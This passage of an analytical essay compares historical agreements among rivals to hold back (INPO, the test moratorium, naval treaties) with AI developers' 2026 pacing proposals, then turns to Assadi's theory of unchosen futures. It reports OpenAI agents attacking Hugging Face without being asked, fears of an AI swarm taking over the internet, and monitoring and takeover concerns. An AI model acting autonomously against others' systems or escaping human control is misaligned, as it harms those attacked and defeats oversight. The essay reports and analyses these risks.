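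American nuclear companies made a more demanding agreement. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. Every year, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes compulsory meetings where the heads of weak plants have to tell the others how they will improve.

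INPO can also make poor performance expensive. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first fifteen years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, and that its grades affect what a plant pays for insurance. Some members challenged its authority in the first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more.

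The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant that ignores the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They add that regulation protected nuclear companies from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. A utility in Ohio could not win customers in Georgia by spending less on safety, so the companies lost little by holding one another to a high standard.

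In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation with transforming safety. He explains persuasively how the pressure worked, but its effect is hard to measure because every operator belonged to INPO and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO also kept its reports confidential. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 of them and concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had failed to deal with problems described in them, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. INPO is still operating after more than 46 years, and in 2026 it published a joint report with the commission on American nuclear safety.

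### Nuclear tests and battleships

States that agree to hold back have no regulator above them. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Each announced that it would not test while the talks continued. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November, and then none of the three tested a bomb for almost three years.

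The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing without a treaty or inspections. Instruments abroad could detect the fallout and shock waves from an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The Geneva talks stalled largely over how many inspections each side would allow on its own territory. Meanwhile France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

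On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would start testing again, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more followed over the next two months, including the largest ever. A series like that takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while they were still observing the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. Other countries could detect the explosions immediately, but by then the Soviet Union already had a lead. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty, still in force, that banned tests everywhere except underground, the one place where they could not easily check on each other.

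An agreement on battleships lasted longer. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large new fleets. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two smaller naval powers, France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with limited exceptions, and to scrap many of the ones they had. For every 5 tons of battleships that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy could each keep 1.75.

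Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower limit because he foresaw that Japan would lose an arms race against the much richer United States. Other Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating and dangerous. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions, so the American negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60 percent.

The treaty set up no inspections, but a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can usually watch. Some countries built ships heavier than they admitted. A bigger problem was that the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. That treaty also extended the halt in battleship building to 1936.

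By then Japan's politics had changed. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of the naval limits had gained control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had already begun designing the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built, in secret, and when construction began in 1937 the shipyard hid it behind screens. The notice rule gave the other navies two years' warning, compared with the two days the Soviet Union gave.

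### What the lasting agreements had in common

The table compares the seven agreements, starting with the shortest.

| Agreement | Parties | Could others see cheating? | Outside rivals | Shared fear | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, almost 3 years | 3 states | Explosions mostly, preparations rarely | France | Fallout and nuclear war | No authority above the parties |
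| Sugar Institute, about 8 years | 14 firms | Often, because prices were public | Beet sugar producers | Price wars | Sued and won |
| Washington Treaty, almost 15 years | 5 states | Mostly | Germany and the Soviet Union | A ruinous arms race | No authority above the parties |
| Broadcasters' television code, 30 years | Hundreds of stations | Yes | Stations outside the code | Government regulation | Sued and won |
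| Responsible Care, since 1989 | Well over 100 firms | Hardly | Most chemical companies | Public distrust | Regulated pollution separately |
| INPO, since 1979 | All US nuclear operators | Yes, through inspections | None in nuclear power | Another accident | Could close a plant |
| Distillers' ban, 60 years on radio and 48 on television | Members of a trade association | Yes | Beer and wine companies | Probably regulation | Favored the ban but never required it |

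The smallest group had the shortest agreement, so having few parties was not enough to make an agreement last. Being able to see the cheating didn't save an agreement either, unless somebody could punish it. Seagram's commercial was public, and the other distillers' only real response was to advertise too. By contrast, a nuclear operator with a bad grade faced higher insurance costs, an awkward meeting with its peers, and possibly the federal regulator.

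Fear of disaster seems to help most when a party's own carelessness could cause the disaster and others would notice the carelessness in time, as was the case for nuclear operators. Chemical companies mostly feared for their reputation, and King and Lenox point out that they could protect it by improving public perceptions without polluting less. The nuclear powers feared fallout and war, but each also feared falling behind, and one more test did not make war much more likely.

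Governments sued the sugar refiners and the broadcasters, whose customers paid for their restraint. Governments supported the nuclear operators, and politicians tried to bring back the distillers' ban, because these agreements were meant to protect people outside the industry. The broadcasters' code is a partial exception, because it also spared viewers some commercials.

Several agreements lasted partly because rivals could still compete in other ways. Distillers who stayed off television still spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996. Navies that stopped building battleships built cruisers, and the 1963 test ban treaty allows nuclear powers to test underground. The rivals therefore held back less than the long life of these agreements suggests.

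Seven agreements are too few to show which conditions matter most, and famous cases may not be typical. Researchers are also more likely to find agreements that last. Suppose ten agreements begin every year, of which six collapse after one year and four last ten years. At any time, 46 agreements are running, and 40 of them are ones that last ten years. A researcher who studied all 46 would find that 87 percent last a decade, although only 40 percent of new agreements do. Levenstein and Suslow's 50 cartels from detailed histories lasted 14 years on average, longer than the average in any of their larger samples. Rivals who discussed holding back but never reached an agreement usually left no record.

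## Are AI developers racing or holding back together?

The companies building the most capable AI models, known as *frontier* models, are a current test of whether foresight helps rivals hold back. There are few of them, their leaders watch one another closely, and many of those leaders say competition is pushing them to move faster than they think is safe. The companies have often promised restraint, but outsiders see so little of what happens inside them that it is hard to tell how much they have shown.

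### Promises with a way out

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to publish plans for handling severe risks from AI. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

Companies then began to spell out what they would do if rivals were less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment.

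The AI developer Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy therefore offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

There is a reasonable argument for making a pause conditional on rivals pausing too. A Fudan University account of one pause proposal explains that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so the proposal asks well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, took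 this to mean that a market leader was prepared to halt its most lucrative work. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called it "a pledge that never has to be kept," arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

The June offer resembles a baker's promise to close on Sundays if a competing baker does too. The first baker loses no sales until the competitor closes, but the competitor now knows he would not be closing alone.

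### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures and described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the statement did not commit any of them to slow down.

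John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A fact is *common knowledge* when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Rivals in a coordination game may need little more than common knowledge to start holding back, but rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would still race.

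On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

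In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law stood in the way, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did.

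According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the rivals replied the same day. Within an hour Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right," although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

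Berkowitz suggested that the companies might be trying to avoid a harsher crackdown, since Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause and members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections. Fear of regulation probably helped keep liquor off American television for decades, so restraint can last even when its motives are mixed. But the company heads had endorsed slowing down without agreeing on what "slow" meant.

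### A lawsuit and an accord

Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

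The plaintiffs treat the July statement as an early stage of the agreement, as Huamani (2026) reports in more detail in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint," but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

American courts generally require more than similar behavior by rivals to find an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs can point to a public invitation and three public acceptances within nine hours, although none of the acceptances promised anything definite. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can legally slow down only on their own, which the companies say would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

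Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The Lawfare article argues that legal uncertainty already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

The US government has so far supported a more modest step. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on the companies' internal controls. CNA (2026) reports that on December 3 officials and the companies set deadlines for carrying it out. By the end of December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its controls,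 and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review its compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop its models.

### What exactly to slow

The most detailed proposal came from the AI Futures Project, a research group outside the companies. Its paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on November 18, proposes limiting the *compute*, or computer-chip time, that a company spends on making its models more capable. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Companies would then shift chips away from capabilities research.

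In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company begins with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research and 19 percent in serving customers. Under restraint, capabilities research gets 19 percent and customers get 51. The company could then serve well over twice as many customers, which would recover some of what restraint costs. The subscribers who sued might also lose less than they expect, at least in the short run.

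Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI extremely fast, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to build something more durable. They say they have little confidence in any particular detail. The line is hard to draw because research meant to make a model safer often makes it more useful too. They would count such work as capabilities research, which could discourage some safety work.

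They also argue that almost any form of pacing needs these audits. Without them, a company could follow a safety rule on some of its chips, break it on others and misreport what those chips were doing.

Amodei prefers limits on the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law that would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and require outside testing. A regulator could block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, except for safety work, and the regulator could extend the wait. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), he compared this wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

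Larsen and Dean's cap would slow every company by a similar proportion, whether or not its models were dangerous. Amodei's thresholds would slow only companies whose safety work had fallen behind. This would reward safety work, but a regulator would have to judge how safe a model is, which is much harder than counting chip hours. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei's essay leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency.

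A few hours later, OpenAI published its own text, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

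OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. A shared limit would require companies to use the same test and keep its text out of their training data. UA.News adds that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

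### Six weeks

Amodei also announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before starting. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident caused the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress by January was not good enough.

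Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued. Diario TI reports that Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

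Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But it would offset only part of Anthropic's recent speedup. The testing nonprofit METR had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still be advancing about 77 percent faster than before. It probably lost less, because other research continued.

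The 14-day wait is small for similar reasons. For a company that trained three frontier models a year, it would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for 42 days of that year. The wait that Amodei wants the law to require would raise that to 180 to 270 days, which would slow research far more, though older models would stay in use.

Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original start date, will know the real one, and decides when the safety work is good enough. The company also released its new products on time. But the same post notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for a public share offering. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the prospectus is better evidence of a postponement than the essay is.

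Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but a major index was adding the company at that day's close, which required many funds to buy.

OpenAI says it too has accepted a "real competitive cost." In September it stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. It complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals hold themselves to comparable standards.

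### Words, costs and checks

The steps differ in what they cost the companies and in how much anyone else can confirm.

| Step in 2026 | Cost to the companies | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Employee statement, July | Little | Only who signed |
| Chiefs' endorsements, September 12 | Little, apart from the lawsuit | Only what they wrote |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Large, by its own account | Little beyond its own account |
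| White House accord, September 29 | Audits and staff | Possibly more once auditors start work |
| Anthropic's evaluators, autumn | Some loss of secrecy | Whatever the evaluators may see and report |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Up to six weeks or more | The prospectus, but not the dates |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a verified action, because they work inside the company and do not depend on its essays. Amodei says they have started, and OpenAI made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi says he thinks the promise has not been fully kept. He reports that both companies let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, did not give them the full access of an employee. He also doubts that the risk reports Amodei wants to make compulsory would restrain a company determined to game them.

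METR's estimate, the clearest outside finding so far, shows that Anthropic is speeding up. This is consistent with the delay, since a company can postpone one training run while its work as a whole accelerates. But it means that nobody outside the companies has yet confirmed that any frontier company is developing AI more slowly than it would have without the talk of pacing.

Amodei also believes that companies can gain by being careful, which he calls a "race to the top." Anthropic asks recruits who were drawn by one of its safety practices to tell the employers they turned down, and he says those employers soon become more interested in the practice. If skilled people and customers prefer careful companies, some restraint benefits a company even without an agreement. Zvi replies that candidates may praise safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and that the company leads this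 race by also racing toward superintelligence.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics say that the leading companies want rules that would protect them. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. The critics' case gained some support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

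Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but people can sincerely believe in a rule that also makes them rich. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, gives a better reason to doubt the charge of regulatory capture. He says capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the companies are arguing about AI rules in the open.

If only the leaders slowed down, the companies behind them would benefit. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also held back companies trying to catch up. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would face tests and audits that the leaders had already learned to pass. Whether the cost of those tests and audits kept newcomers out would depend on how it compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which is already very high.

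The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in another complaint, that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could in theory stop on its own. Sacks made the same point in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay partly meet that challenge, though neither was long.

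The companies are also asking for help from a president who has dismissed the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX." He signed the accord anyway, but a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept slower growth to reduce it.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

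Amodei accepts that pacing among democracies can last only as long as American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly Chinese ones. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If all American companies matched Anthropic's six-week delay while Chinese companies carried on, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap would use up all of it, as would the extra year or two that Amodei would like for alignment research.

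The arithmetic may be too pessimistic. Anthropic claims in a policy paper that Chinese developers stay close partly by getting around export controls on chips and by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. To the extent that they depend on distillation, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether Chinese companies could advance the frontier on their own once they reached it.

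Anthropic's paper proposes to create more room to slow down by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation, which it says might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Amodei also wants both talks with China and firm export controls. The controls would allow a longer American slowdown, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing to join one. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposed agreement to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global framework without China was not quite global.

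The weaker side in a race may accept a limit. Japan agreed to a smaller battle fleet in 1922 because its chief delegate expected to lose an arms race with the United States. Chinese developers have less reason to expect to lose while they are only months behind. They could also benefit from American restraint without holding back themselves, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the danger depends on the leading firm.

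There is little sign so far that Chinese developers would slow down. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude in China in September. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did join a common promise in Seoul in 2024, but that promise let each signatory set its own thresholds. A limit on speed would be much more demanding, and Chinese companies would have to let foreigners verify that they were keeping to it.

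## What would let owners leave the competition for good?

Even if American and Chinese developers agreed to slow down and could check on each other, they might start racing again a few years later. To leave a competition for good, rivals need something that holds them back for as long as anyone could gain by breaking away. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi could think of only three conditions that could do this for the whole world: a world government, very strong cooperation between states, or weapons and distances that make defense much easier than attack.

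### A future that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, judged by what the most powerful groups would have picked beforehand if they could. A compromise that leaves all of them a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen. So does competition that people set up on purpose, as when a country lets businesses compete for customers. An evolutionary future might turn out well, and the people living in it may like it, because competition can change what people want.

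Assadi's main example is farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers gradually moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease, and the writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

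Suppose a valley can feed 100 hunter-gatherers or 1,000 farmers. If 100 farmers settle there and their numbers grow by half a percent a year, they reach 1,000 after about 460 years and outnumber a neighboring band of 100 hunter-gatherers ten to one. A band that foresaw this could have started farming early and accepted the worse diet. It could have refused to farm and eventually lost its land. Or it could have asked other bands not to farm either, but the agreement would have had to cover the whole continent and last for thousands of years.

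The shift to farming involved both selection and switching, since some hunter-gatherers disappeared and others became farmers. It is harder to establish how much they minded. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi conceded that no memoirs survive from people who became farmers against their wishes. He regards the story as a plausible account of a very large change, which is enough to show that such a change could happen again.

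### Why competition may tighten again

The modern world does not look like this. Nuclear power is generally safer than fossil fuels, and cheap energy would help countries compete, yet many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily. Religions and constitutions last for centuries without any obvious advantage in growth.

Assadi gives two reasons to expect less freedom later. People now have far more than they need to survive because economies have grown faster than populations. In the interview he argued that this growth can't continue forever, because the laws of nature probably allow only one best way, or a few, to do most tasks. Once people find those ways, growth will slow, and a rising population could bring incomes back down to subsistence. He acknowledged that researchers dispute whether the population will keep rising. If digital minds ever exist, they would remove much of that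 doubt, since anyone could copy them cheaply.

The other reason is that technology now changes quickly. A practice that suits one generation's machines may not suit the next, so selection rarely has time to spread it everywhere. If progress stopped, the practices best suited to the final technology could keep spreading until almost everyone used them.

*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, describes a similar limit. Scholars have long disagreed about whether technology shapes societies or societies choose their technology. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right, but at different scales. An Amish district can refuse the tractor, but military and economic competition restricts what a large group of states can refuse over a century or more.

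Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports the military half of this argument. They argue that leaders do more to speed up technology adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other states, and they found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This fits the history of Tokugawa Japan, where gunsmiths stopped improving their guns once one family dominated the country and no foreign power threatened it.

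### A world government

A world government could forbid a practice that helps whoever adopts it but harms everyone once it spreads. Rivals could no longer gain by breaking the rule, because the government could punish them anywhere.

Governments might create such an authority voluntarily. International bodies rely on weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, offers help with civilian nuclear power and withholds it from countries that seem to be building weapons. Assadi thinks a world government could also come from a movement that nobody expects. In the year 600, someone guessing who would soon rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

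The alternative is conquest by a state whose economy grows much faster than the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent during the industrial revolution. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with about 15 percent today, such as China or the United States, to 95 percent.

That seems too high. Britain's economy grew about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent of world output to about 75 percent. To reach 95 percent, it would have to grow more than 100 times as much as everyone else. Even then, a few nuclear weapons might let the remaining states hold out. North Korea, for example, has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its influence.

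A world government would also have to last. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

### Cooperation without a ruler

Groups sometimes manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. The political economist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples, including the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart not to interfere with each other, and drew lots for the spots. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. A fisher who found someone else in his spot had good reason to complain, so the system needed no outside police.

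States have also cooperated on a larger scale, for example to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But they find it hard to agree when they cannot tell how strong the others are or trust them to keep a promise. Assadi takes this analysis mostly from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational governments go to war.

Suppose two countries dispute 100 square miles, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 square miles. War is then worth 50 square miles to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, so both would do better to divide the land 60–40 without fighting. But if holding the extra land raised the stronger country's chance of winning to 75 percent, it could later threaten a war worth only 15 to its neighbor. A weaker country that foresees this may prefer to fight now. In that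 case, foresight prevents a bargain that both sides would accept if the stronger country could commit not to demand more later.

Each state could deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if it breaks the agreement. The deposit has to exceed what the state would gain by cheating, so this suits fishing quotas better than a race whose winner might dominate the world. Another proposal is for rivals to jointly build robots that enforce their treaty. They would then have to trust the robots' software, which could be hard. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that looked legitimate to expert readers but would accept fakes, and the winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material.

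Cooperation would also be easier if people wanted the same things. Political opponents might agree more once they had better evidence about which policies work. Richer people may see less reason to fight if each additional dollar matters less to them. Assadi warns that this second effect depends on human psychology, which may change.

### When a defender can ignore everyone else

Groups that are safe from attack don't need an agreement. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the good land on the large continents, but they couldn't reach some remote islands until they had the ships. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may be an example, and some of them still hunt and gather.

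Defense in space may one day be easier than attack, for the reasons that made Shulman hopeful about his patient civilization. On Earth, a group can lose the protection of an easy defense through no fault of its own. Japan's isolation ended when foreign steamships arrived, and Japan could not have stopped other countries from building them. Defenders also have to accept being poorer than their rivals.

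### What enforcement costs

Assadi's argument gives a minimum for the chance of an evolutionary future. The minimum is the chance that there will be no world government, times the chance that there will then be no strong cooperation, times the chance that defense will then have no strong advantage. Someone who gives each of these three remedies a 30 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34 percent or more. The chance could be higher because a world government might not use its power or might fall apart.

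Assadi concludes that people need to be very confident of at least one remedy to dismiss the danger. Moderate confidence in all three could also be enough, since a 63 percent chance for each lowers the minimum risk to 5 percent. But the remedies may well fail together, because distrust that prevents a world government would also make treaties harder. The argument also assumes that there is no fourth remedy, though Assadi says only that it is difficult to see one.

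Each remedy but the last gives someone the power to stop others from competing, and whoever holds that power could use it for other purposes. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state might be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning world government might gradually become less effective if no rival exposed its mistakes. Assadi therefore suggests that it may be better to promote cooperation among states than a single government.

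His definition doesn't account for part of this drawback. He would say that humanity had chosen its future if some group of people decided what goals to give the AI systems that run the world. A dictator who permanently fixed the world's goals would also end the competition, but almost everyone would have as little say as the early farmers did.

### What loyal advisers could add

AI could improve the chances of cooperation if each owner had a system that tried to serve her. Assadi thinks such assistants might help leaders foresee the likely results of their actions, handle more complicated negotiations and control their tempers. He suggests that the leaders who started the First World War might have held back if they had understood that it would be a total war. AI could also make bargains easier to reach and help a state prove one fact about its forces without revealing the rest.

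Some people expect advisers to do much more. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that he and his colleagues recommended developing AI delegates to speak for people, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers this one of the best approaches. In online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that owners would simply ask their AI where a plan was leading, and that shareholders who learned they would lose control of their company would vote against it. They would need no agreement with anyone, because each would be protecting her own power.

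The critic's argument works best against dangers that an owner brings on herself and doesn't help much when the danger comes from what rivals do. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of AI layoffs foresee the lost sales exactly and still automate too much, so an adviser could tell them nothing useful. In the coordination game between the two bakers, each baker needed only a trusted message that the other would close, which advisers could carry.

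### Loyalty and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control from problems of cooperation. In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then deal with one another. A principal can do badly because her agent doesn't act on her wishes, which is a control problem, or because the agents fail to work well together, which is a cooperation problem. Each problem can come from a difference in goals or from a lack of skill, and Sourbut and colleagues showed that all of these affect how well the principals do.

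Suppose the two bakers, who each got 3 when both closed on Sundays and 1 when both opened, let AI systems decide for a single Sunday. Two loyal systems both open, so each baker gets 1. If both systems were faulty and each closed at random half the time, the bakers would get 2.25 each on average. Repairing both systems would therefore leave both bakers worse off, but each would still want to repair her own, because a loyal system earns 3 on average against a faulty rival.

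Repeated games give loyal agents more options. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models in ten-round games. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if its partner defected once, it defected in every later round. It did worse in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, because it kept choosing its own favorite instead of taking turns. A little foresight helped, since GPT-4 coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

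In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied how likely each game was to end. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adjusted their play to the chance of another round, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lowered their scores. These models are now old, and a game with two players and two choices is much simpler than competition in an industry. But the results suggest that AI advisers from different companies may approach the same negotiation differently, and an owner may not notice this when she chooses one.

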